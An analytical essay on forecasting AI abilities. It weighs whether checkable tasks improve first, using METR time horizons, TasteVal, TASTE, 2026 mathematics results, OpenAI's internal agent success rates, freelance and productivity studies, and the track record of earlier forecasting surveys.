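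*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether measurable properties of METR's tasks predict how hard AI finds them, and found little or no support for any of its hypotheses. The author attributes this mainly to limits in the data and method, but also became more doubtful that simple, measurable properties can describe where AI is unusually strong. METR's tasks are also poorly suited to testing the effect of checkability, because a program scores all of them.

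The same essay cites METR's suggestion that AI agents do better on the coding benchmark MirrorCode than on METR's own tasks. One possible reason is that MirrorCode provides precise specifications that a program can check, and another is that AI companies already train on similar tasks. These explanations are hard to separate because companies have good reason to train most heavily on tasks they can check.

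### METR's tests of judgment

For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

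The reported results of the first test seem to conflict. According to news reports, METR's employees did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas it rates models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if METR would only want to use evaluations that are well above the bar.

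The ratings are more informative to a forecaster than the count of useful designs, because that count can stay at zero while the designs steadily improve. The all-or-nothing scores that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised have the same problem. The ratings show clear improvement within a year on a task that no program can check.

The philosophical test has a less definite standard. METR (2026) used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and the November test probably used the same or similar material. When ratings are the only standard, a low score means a model disagrees with the raters, who could be wrong.

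Anthropic's TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) benchmark gives a better idea of how large such a gap can be. It tests whether a model can tell which of two research proposals experienced AI safety researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers rated them. At first the researchers agreed very little, so they discussed their ratings and revised them. The final benchmark has 92 comparisons among 50 proposals, and an expert would agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time.

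The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at a low one. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's best result was a little over a third of the way from guessing to the human rate. Even if all 92 comparisons were independent, the 95% margin of error around 60% would be about 10 points, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

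TASTE also shows why human opinion is a labor-intensive replacement for an automatic check. If each expert independently picks the better proposal 77% of the time, a majority vote of seven experts would be right about 95% of the time, so seven people would have to read both proposals to produce one fairly reliable reward. Adding experts would help less if they shared the same prejudices.

The same model can also perform well on some tasks and poorly on others. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

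### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

Models have done much better on *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a different test of research judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* divides taste into a strategic part, choosing which problem to work on, and a tactical part, choosing how to work on it. TasteVal measures only the tactical part, because each task specifies the problem.

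Its eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and training language models. A model or a human expert acts as the Researcher, who describes an experiment in words. Another AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result, so differences in coding skill should not affect the comparison. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. Each run allows 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall.

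Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the human standard.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing two Researchers need to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to matching the expert's final score in about 17 hours instead of 40. It refused one task, so its average covers the other seven. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with an expert.

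Choosing an experiment is a judgment in that no program can determine which one the Researcher should run next. Jaffe and Sherburn also created the tasks from scratch, so a model could not look up a good solution, but they deliberately made the tasks easy to verify. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and the Researcher sees a score after each successful experiment. An AI company could therefore reward models for good final scores on such tasks, even if nobody could say whether each choice along the way was wise. Reinforcement learning requires only a checkable outcome, so for forecasting, TasteVal belongs with the checkable tasks.

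This may be part of why models look so much better on TasteVal than on TASTE. A model that was right to disagree with the experts would gain on TasteVal but lose on TASTE.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the visible score matters by hiding it in four of the tasks. The models knew a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and they had no validation data to measure progress with. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own test sets in almost every run, but Opus 4.5's often predicted the hidden score poorly.

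With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could also see their scores, so the comparison is unfair to the models. Even if hiding the score does halve a model's efficiency, the compute multiplier of frontier models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and at that pace models would make up the difference in about three months.

TasteVal provides little evidence about originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' official submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The human submissions had none either; 20% of them tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined existing components and 8% changed at least one component. The tasks may not require invention, or 40 hours on one chip may be too little for invention to be worthwhile.

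The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored later improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A model can evidently be more efficient than an expert overall and still be worse at one part of the job.

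TasteVal also shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of measure. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 but has grown much faster since, and its recent trend implies a 16-fold gain over a year. In the same runs, the quality of models' final results relative to the expert's has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration, which implies a gain of about 1.8-fold over a year.

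In a related test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. They have closed half the gap between the error from simply guessing the run's previous score and the lowest achievable error. If the current trend continues, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

None of these trends shows how a model will do on a particular task. Jaffe and Sherburn report that multipliers for single tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. The average is a geometric mean, so two tasks with multipliers of 23 and 0.23 would average 2.3.

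### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether checkability matters separately from training data. Nobody has written down the solution to an open problem, so a model cannot learn it from existing text, but a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

The results of 2026 fit the checkability rule well. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

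But the rule does not show which mathematical problems AI will solve. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and made progress on roughly 9%. In principle, a computer could check a formal proof for any of the others too, so something else must have separated the 9% from the rest. A forecaster who knew only that mathematics is checkable could not have picked out those problems.

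Many of the results also lacked a formal check. About 45% of OpenAI's papers included computer-checkable proof code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026). *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error led the company to withdraw three papers a day after posting them.

Redwood Research's version of the rule, which concerns software, adds the condition that a task needs few new ideas. The mathematics results suggest that this condition does not apply everywhere. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof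 contains a completely new construction. The absence of inventions in TasteVal is therefore weak evidence that originality is a general barrier.

### Exceptions and after-the-fact explanations

AI systems gained some abilities early without any automatic check. The clearest example is fluent prose, and another is their strong results on GDPval, where human experts judge the work. Other tasks remain hard for AI even though a check exists. GPT-5, for example, failed some METR tasks at every attempt. Automatic scoring has not brought faster progress on WeirdML either.

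The following table compares six tasks on the four properties. The entries are rough, and some are debatable.

| Task | Automatic check | Plenty of examples | Quick feedback | Recent in evolution | AI performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code that passes tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Prove an open conjecture | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Strong on some |
| Write fluent prose | No | Yes | No | Yes | Strong |
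| Score philosophical arguments | No | Yes | No | Yes | Below people |
| Design an AI evaluation | No | Few | No | Yes | Borderline |
| Make coffee in a real kitchen | Partly | Few | Yes | No | Two-minute horizon in 2025 |

No single property explains every result in the last column. Checkability does not explain fluent prose, and abundant data does not explain the weak results on philosophical arguments, since philosophers have written a great deal. Moravec's observation explains why making coffee is hard for machines, but it implies that they should do better on philosophical arguments. It also implies that perception should be hard for them, yet by January 2025 AI already matched people on long-standing benchmarks for recognising images and speech, according to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

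A supporter of any one rule can explain away its exceptions using another. They might say that AI wrote fluent prose early because of the training data, that making coffee is hard because it requires perception, and that AI recognises speech well because developers had many recordings to train on. These explanations may all be true, but four yes-or-no properties allow 16 kinds of task. It is therefore easy to find a combination that fits a few examples, and choosing one after seeing the results is not forecasting.

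The meaning of "checkable" can also be stretched to fit new results. Before TasteVal, choosing experiments would have been a natural example of a skill that no program could check. Now that Opus 5.5 has outperformed the experts, a forecaster could say that the skill was checkable all along. Forecasts about mathematics can be defended in a similar way. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners argue that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. That is a reasonable view of mathematics, but it also lets a forecaster who expected AI to fail at mathematics say that the hard part is still to come.

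Forecasters could avoid this problem by deciding how to measure checkability before they see how well AI does. They could record how long a check takes, what it costs and how often independent checkers agree. By these measures, TasteVal's tasks are much easier to check than TASTE's, which matches the models' results. But two benchmarks are far too few to establish a rule, and this comparison was made after the results were known.

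### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. In their first open-ended evaluations, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents wrote.

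METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 is consistent with such a gap. METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, although Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

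These results are good evidence that a gap exists, but showing that it is growing requires measuring both kinds of task at several dates. The answer can also depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. In TasteVal's four tasks with a hidden score, the difference between the normal multiplier and the one without a visible score was 0.08 for Opus 4.5 and 0.58 for the newer Opus 5.0, a roughly sevenfold increase. However, the ratio between the two multipliers fell from about 2.5 to 2.1. Jaffe and Sherburn found no evidence that progress was slower when the score was hidden. Their hidden-score tasks are much less open-ended than writing a research paper, so the papers may show a gap that these tasks miss.

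The opposing view is that AI keeps gaining skills it supposedly lacked. The Carnegie Endowment noted in early 2025 that many prominent claims about what people can do and AI cannot had quickly proved false, and that lasting benchmarks had become hard to create. Language models could not reliably do arithmetic in 2021, but five years later they were proving famous conjectures. On this view, predicting that AI will improve only at what it already does well is bold and contradicts recent history.

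This is a strong argument against treating any current weakness as permanent. But the list of refuted claims is probably biased towards tasks that are easy to check, because a claim about AI can be refuted quickly only if it can be tested quickly. A claim that AI lacks good strategic judgment could be false for years before anyone showed that it was. The argument also can't be used to predict the order in which missing skills will arrive, or whether a particular one will take one year or fifteen.

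The improvement in the evaluations that models design is better evidence for this view, because no program can check those designs. But two ratings cannot establish a rate of improvement. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations regularly as models improve. If the reviewers keep the same standard, the results could eventually show how far AI performance on open-ended work lags behind performance on checkable work. For now, AI will probably master checkable tasks as a group before other tasks, but the length of the delay is very uncertain. It could be as little as three months if hiding the score in TasteVal captures most of the difficulty, or many years if the hardest part is choosing a problem worth solving.

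## Records of AI performance in real work

Researchers have few benchmarks for open-ended work, but people already give AI agents such work every day. Records of this use include tasks that nobody chose for being easy to score, so they can help show whether benchmark trends carry over to real work. However, the results depend on which tasks people choose to give an agent and on someone's judgment afterwards of whether it succeeded.

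### OpenAI's data on its own researchers

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

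Success varied widely between kinds of task. From the start of August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users), so an overall average would have been a poor guide to either.

Checkability doesn't obviously explain this difference. A program can test serving code and measure its speed, whereas deciding whether a training run has gone wrong takes some judgment. The difference may instead arise because monitoring tasks are shorter, or because most runs have no problems, in which case an agent that always reported "no problem" would usually be right.

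The percentages also depend on how OpenAI recognises success. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks from January to July, and sorted the tasks by difficulty using an estimate of how long each would take a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 20 failed and 40 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so forecasters should not combine the two reports' figures into one series.

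The November figures count a task as a success only if the agent completed it without help, so a task that ends well after one correction from a researcher does not count. This is a sensible measure of independence, but it could understate what agents can do alone, because people sometimes step in when they don't need to.

A larger problem with extrapolating the trend is that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose that agents' success rates stay fixed at 60% on familiar tasks and 10% on unfamiliar ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are familiar, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise that share to 72%, the overall rate rises to 46%. This would reproduce OpenAI's result for two-to-four-hour tasks without any improvement in the agents.

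The bias could also go the other way. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder work, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI's September report contains evidence for both effects. During 2026, researchers delegated higher-level and longer tasks more often, but they also delegated monitoring more often, and agents have a high success rate at monitoring. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of the bias, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

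Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the company's main support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. One team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments. Agents have probably become useful for this kind of technical help, whatever their exact success rate.

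The records contain much less about choosing research directions. In the September report, high-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the text agents produced. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed for the November study still criticised the agents' research judgment. The researchers said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from the model GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor.

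### Naam's comparison with extrapolated time horizons

OpenAI's success rates are much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the two at an 80% success rate and finds that, for the models concerned, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project, the ratios are 111 and 114.

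Naam gets the extrapolated horizons by converting each model's ECI score into a time horizon, much as Ho and colleagues did. A second comparison uses the most capable model available on 1 September, which has an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the internal figure for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. If the first comparison uses the same internal figures, its extrapolated horizons are about 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

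A model with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours should succeed at more than 80% of two-to-four-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46%. This shortfall of more than 34 percentage points looks less dramatic than the same gap expressed as a 33-fold difference in task length.

OpenAI's published rates provide a rough check on the 12-minute figure. The following table shows the results of fitting METR's formula to the two bands, treating their tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints). The last row shows how much the 80% horizon changes if both rates are off by one percentage point in opposite directions.

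| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 80% horizon with one-point errors | 6–21 minutes | 9–25 minutes |

Naam's 12-minute figure for the 80% horizon is therefore plausible, but these two bands cannot establish it precisely because both lie far above 12 minutes. Estimating the horizon from them requires extending the curve to much shorter tasks. Success rates on those shorter tasks would be better evidence.

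The choice of threshold matters even more for the rate of progress. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. In the table, too, the 80% horizon hardly changes between March and October. But the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold over that period, doubling about every five months, which is not far from the 4.3 months in METR's January estimate. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* calculated that changing the threshold from 50% to 80% would delay a forecast based on METR's recent trend by only a few months, but on OpenAI's data the same change could reduce the measured growth from rapid to almost none.

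One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. A poor conversion from ECI scores to time horizons could account for some of the difference, but the ECI usually predicts METR's 50% horizons with an error much smaller than a factor of 33, or about five doublings. METR's 80% horizons are less trustworthy. If they are about ten times too high, as the reanalysis described earlier concluded, the ratio would fall from 33 to about three.

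Comparing 50% horizons avoids some of this uncertainty. If GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week means 40 hours, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table. That gap is still large, but about half the size of Naam's.

Most of the remaining difference could come from whose working time each figure measures, rather than from AI being worse at real work. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its small comparison they were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know their own systems, a two-hour task in its data might count as a 10-to-36-hour task on METR's scale.

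Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. This could matter for the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare OpenAI's and Google's agents with the best model from any company, because Anthropic had the highest-scoring released model in early August. It matters much less for the ratios of 33 and 41, which match each company's internal figure with the corresponding model. Anthropic has not published comparable success rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether its agents do much better on its own researchers' tasks.

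Impossible tasks are a bigger problem for an 80% threshold. A researcher may ask the agent to analyze data that no longer exists, or to fix a problem beyond its reach. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed less than 80% of the time, however short the tasks were. The next table repeats the October calculation, assuming that the same share of tasks is impossible in both bands.

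| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the other tasks | 80% horizon on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be almost three times as long. That would reduce the gap considerably but not remove it. To measure the share of impossible tasks directly, OpenAI could ask skilled researchers to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

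Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do half of the week-long tasks that an AI company's researchers face. The claim that progress on real work is far slower than METR's trend has weaker support, because it depends heavily on the 80% threshold. A forecaster could still use METR's trend to predict growth in OpenAI's 50% horizon, but would first need internal data to find its starting point.

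### Paid freelance projects

OpenAI's records and METR's tasks both come mainly from software and AI research. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on a wider range of work. It collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, data analysis and video animation. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours.

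The agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare the result with the freelancer's and count the project as a success only if a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good. An otherwise excellent animation with a missing scene could therefore earn no credit.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded at six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

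A forecaster would have had little chance of predicting the 41.3% from first results so close to zero. But Mazeika and colleagues also compared the agents' work with one another's, and by this measure the agents improved steadily even while they all still failed nearly all the projects.

GPT-6 Astra's score also shows how poorly a time horizon in one field carries over to another. The model's horizon is about a working week, so by METR's formula it should succeed on well over half of a typical set of 11.5-hour tasks. It succeeded on only 21% of the freelance projects, probably because many of them require agents to judge images, sound or three-dimensional designs. METR had already found much shorter horizons for tasks that depend on vision.

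The increase to 41.3% is strong evidence that AI can now do a substantial share of these projects. It doesn't show that AI could replace 41% of freelancers, because the projects come with a complete brief and the test leaves out work that requires discussion with a client or cooperation in a team. The overall score also doesn't show which kinds of project agents have mastered.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

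Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task.

Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Fable 5.2 met Epoch AI's standard on any task, so only the partial grades showed a difference between them. Astra averaged 65% and Fable averaged 82%, although the two models roughly tie on the ECI. A forecaster who knew only their index scores would have had no reason to expect a 17-point difference.

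The gap fits the earlier evidence that frontier models differ in their strengths even when their general abilities are close. It is less clear how far the gap would extend to other employers, because all the tasks come from one research organisation. Epoch AI's staff also have their own ideas about good work, but so do most people who decide whether to use an AI's output.

Performance depended on the task and the standard used to judge it. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an employee. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These faults of judgment resemble the weaknesses that TasteVal's experts and OpenAI's researchers described.

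Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about any record in which AI judges AI. OpenAI's September method reduced the risk of this bias by considering only tasks for which its classifier could find the actual outcome. The risk is greater for Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. As The Rundown AI explains, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

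A constant bias in Claude's ratings could not easily produce a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the direction of the trend is probably right. But a newer Claude might rate its work more generously than an older one. Comparing a random sample of ratings from several dates with engineers' ratings of the same work would show whether that had happened.

### Developers with and without AI

Success rates do not show how much time AI saves, since people still have to explain the task and check the result. METR measured AI's effect on completion time in a randomised trial in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

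The trial involved 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, before each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. This removed the problem in OpenAI's data, because developers could not reserve AI for the tasks that suited it. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

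Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut that time by 20%. They knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. Their code also had to meet the standards of large, established projects, whereas code written for METR's benchmark tasks only had to pass an automatic check.

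In OpenAI's November survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This is good evidence that researchers value the agents highly, but a weak basis for calculating how much faster research has become, because the developers in METR's trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

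METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

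Neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference, but METR concluded that the estimates were unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, even on half of their tasks. Among those who did, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made these problems worse.

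Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 60% of the time on five of them and nothing on the others, so the average saving is 30%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up from a study, the average saving on the remaining seven is about 17%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it only covers the tasks that the developer submits.

Measuring time had also become harder, because a developer may work on one task while an agent works on another, or run several agents at once. The hours spent on each task then no longer add up to the working day. METR thought developers were probably getting more benefit from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data provided only weak evidence of how much more. The trials therefore cannot be used to extrapolate a trend, although the first gives a fairly clear result for the developers and tools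 it studied.

Speeding up individual tasks also may not speed up whole projects. Commenting on Anthropic's chart of work led by Claude, Narayanan expects AI to be able to take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. He expects people to still do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to define. He cites as a precedent software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software moderately faster than before, but the benefits for users remain unclear.

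Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds that AI has automated some components of AI research, but that people remain involved and the whole process has not sped up significantly. METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, suggests that AI assistance has already sped up progress there. The effect of AI may differ between the two companies, or they may be using different standards for what counts as an acceleration. Records of delegated tasks cannot settle the question, because they leave out the work that Narayanan expects people to keep. An agent could succeed at every task it received while researchers still spent their time deciding what those tasks should be.

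## How earlier forecasts of AI abilities turned out

Forecasts written before the results existed test extrapolation more directly than records of current work do. They can go wrong in two ways. One is an error of pace, where everything arrives sooner or later than expected and speeding up or slowing down the whole timeline would correct the forecast. The other is an error about tasks, where changing the speed would not help because abilities arrive in a different order from the one expected.

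### Early contests and surveys

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote about forecasts he had commissioned through the platform Hypermind for four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems on which the best model scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that their forecast was so high, but a Google model scored 50.3% within a year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he writes that the forecasters had thought scores as high as the first year's very unlikely. However, progress on a robustness benchmark was slower than they expected, so predicting faster progress on all four benchmarks would not have corrected every forecast.

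The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. According to Hadshar, they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

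| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so misjudging that pace could explain every result in the table. The superforecasters were too optimistic about at least one other technology. Their median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount.

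In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would manage each of 32 narrow tasks. Levermore (2023) judged that their answers implied AI would manage nine of the tasks by the time of his review, and that it had managed ten. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The score would have been 0.26 if every forecast had been later by a factor of 1.5, and 0.29 if every forecast had been earlier by the same factor.

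The researchers had therefore judged the pace well, but their judgments about which tasks would come first added little accuracy. If Levermore scored all 32 tasks, someone who knew only that the researchers expected nine successes could have given every task the same probability, 9/32 or 28%, and scored about 0.216. One review at one date is not conclusive, and Levermore warns that he counted only public successes. Still, the result is what we would expect if the weak form of the claim were true.

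The 2,778 researchers whom Korzekwa and others surveyed for AI Impacts in October 2023 gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists some of their forecasts for single tasks, including 22 years until AI could prove theorems that top journals would publish and 27 years until it could solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for solving such a problem was still about 2054.

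The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize Problem, so these forecasts were more than two decades too late. AI arguably did not solve it alone, since Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, but that hardly excuses an error of this size. The forecasts also got the order wrong. The 2023 respondents expected machines to outperform people at everything about three years before machines solved a Millennium Prize Problem, but AI helped to solve one while it still could not organise a wedding. A constant change in the pace of progress cannot explain this, because it would have shifted the dates without changing their order.

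### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about the pace of AI. Epoch AI published the following results.

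| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
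| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, which explains the second figures in brackets. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the last column may refer to the older figure.

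The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat high on SWE-bench Verified, and much too low on Cybench. Averaged over the four benchmarks with percentage scores, respondents expected 62.5% and the outcome was 69%. The error on this average was less than 7 points, compared with about 10 points on a typical single benchmark. Respondents expected SWE-bench Verified to finish 26 points above Cybench, but it finished slightly below. So they predicted overall progress fairly well but were less accurate about which benchmarks it would occur on.

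Respondents' explanations suggest why. Some who underestimated the Cybench score reasoned only that the tasks were hard, without extending the past trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores. On RE-Bench, those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, the range that contained the outcome, tended to rely more on past rates of improvement than those who forecast higher or lower.

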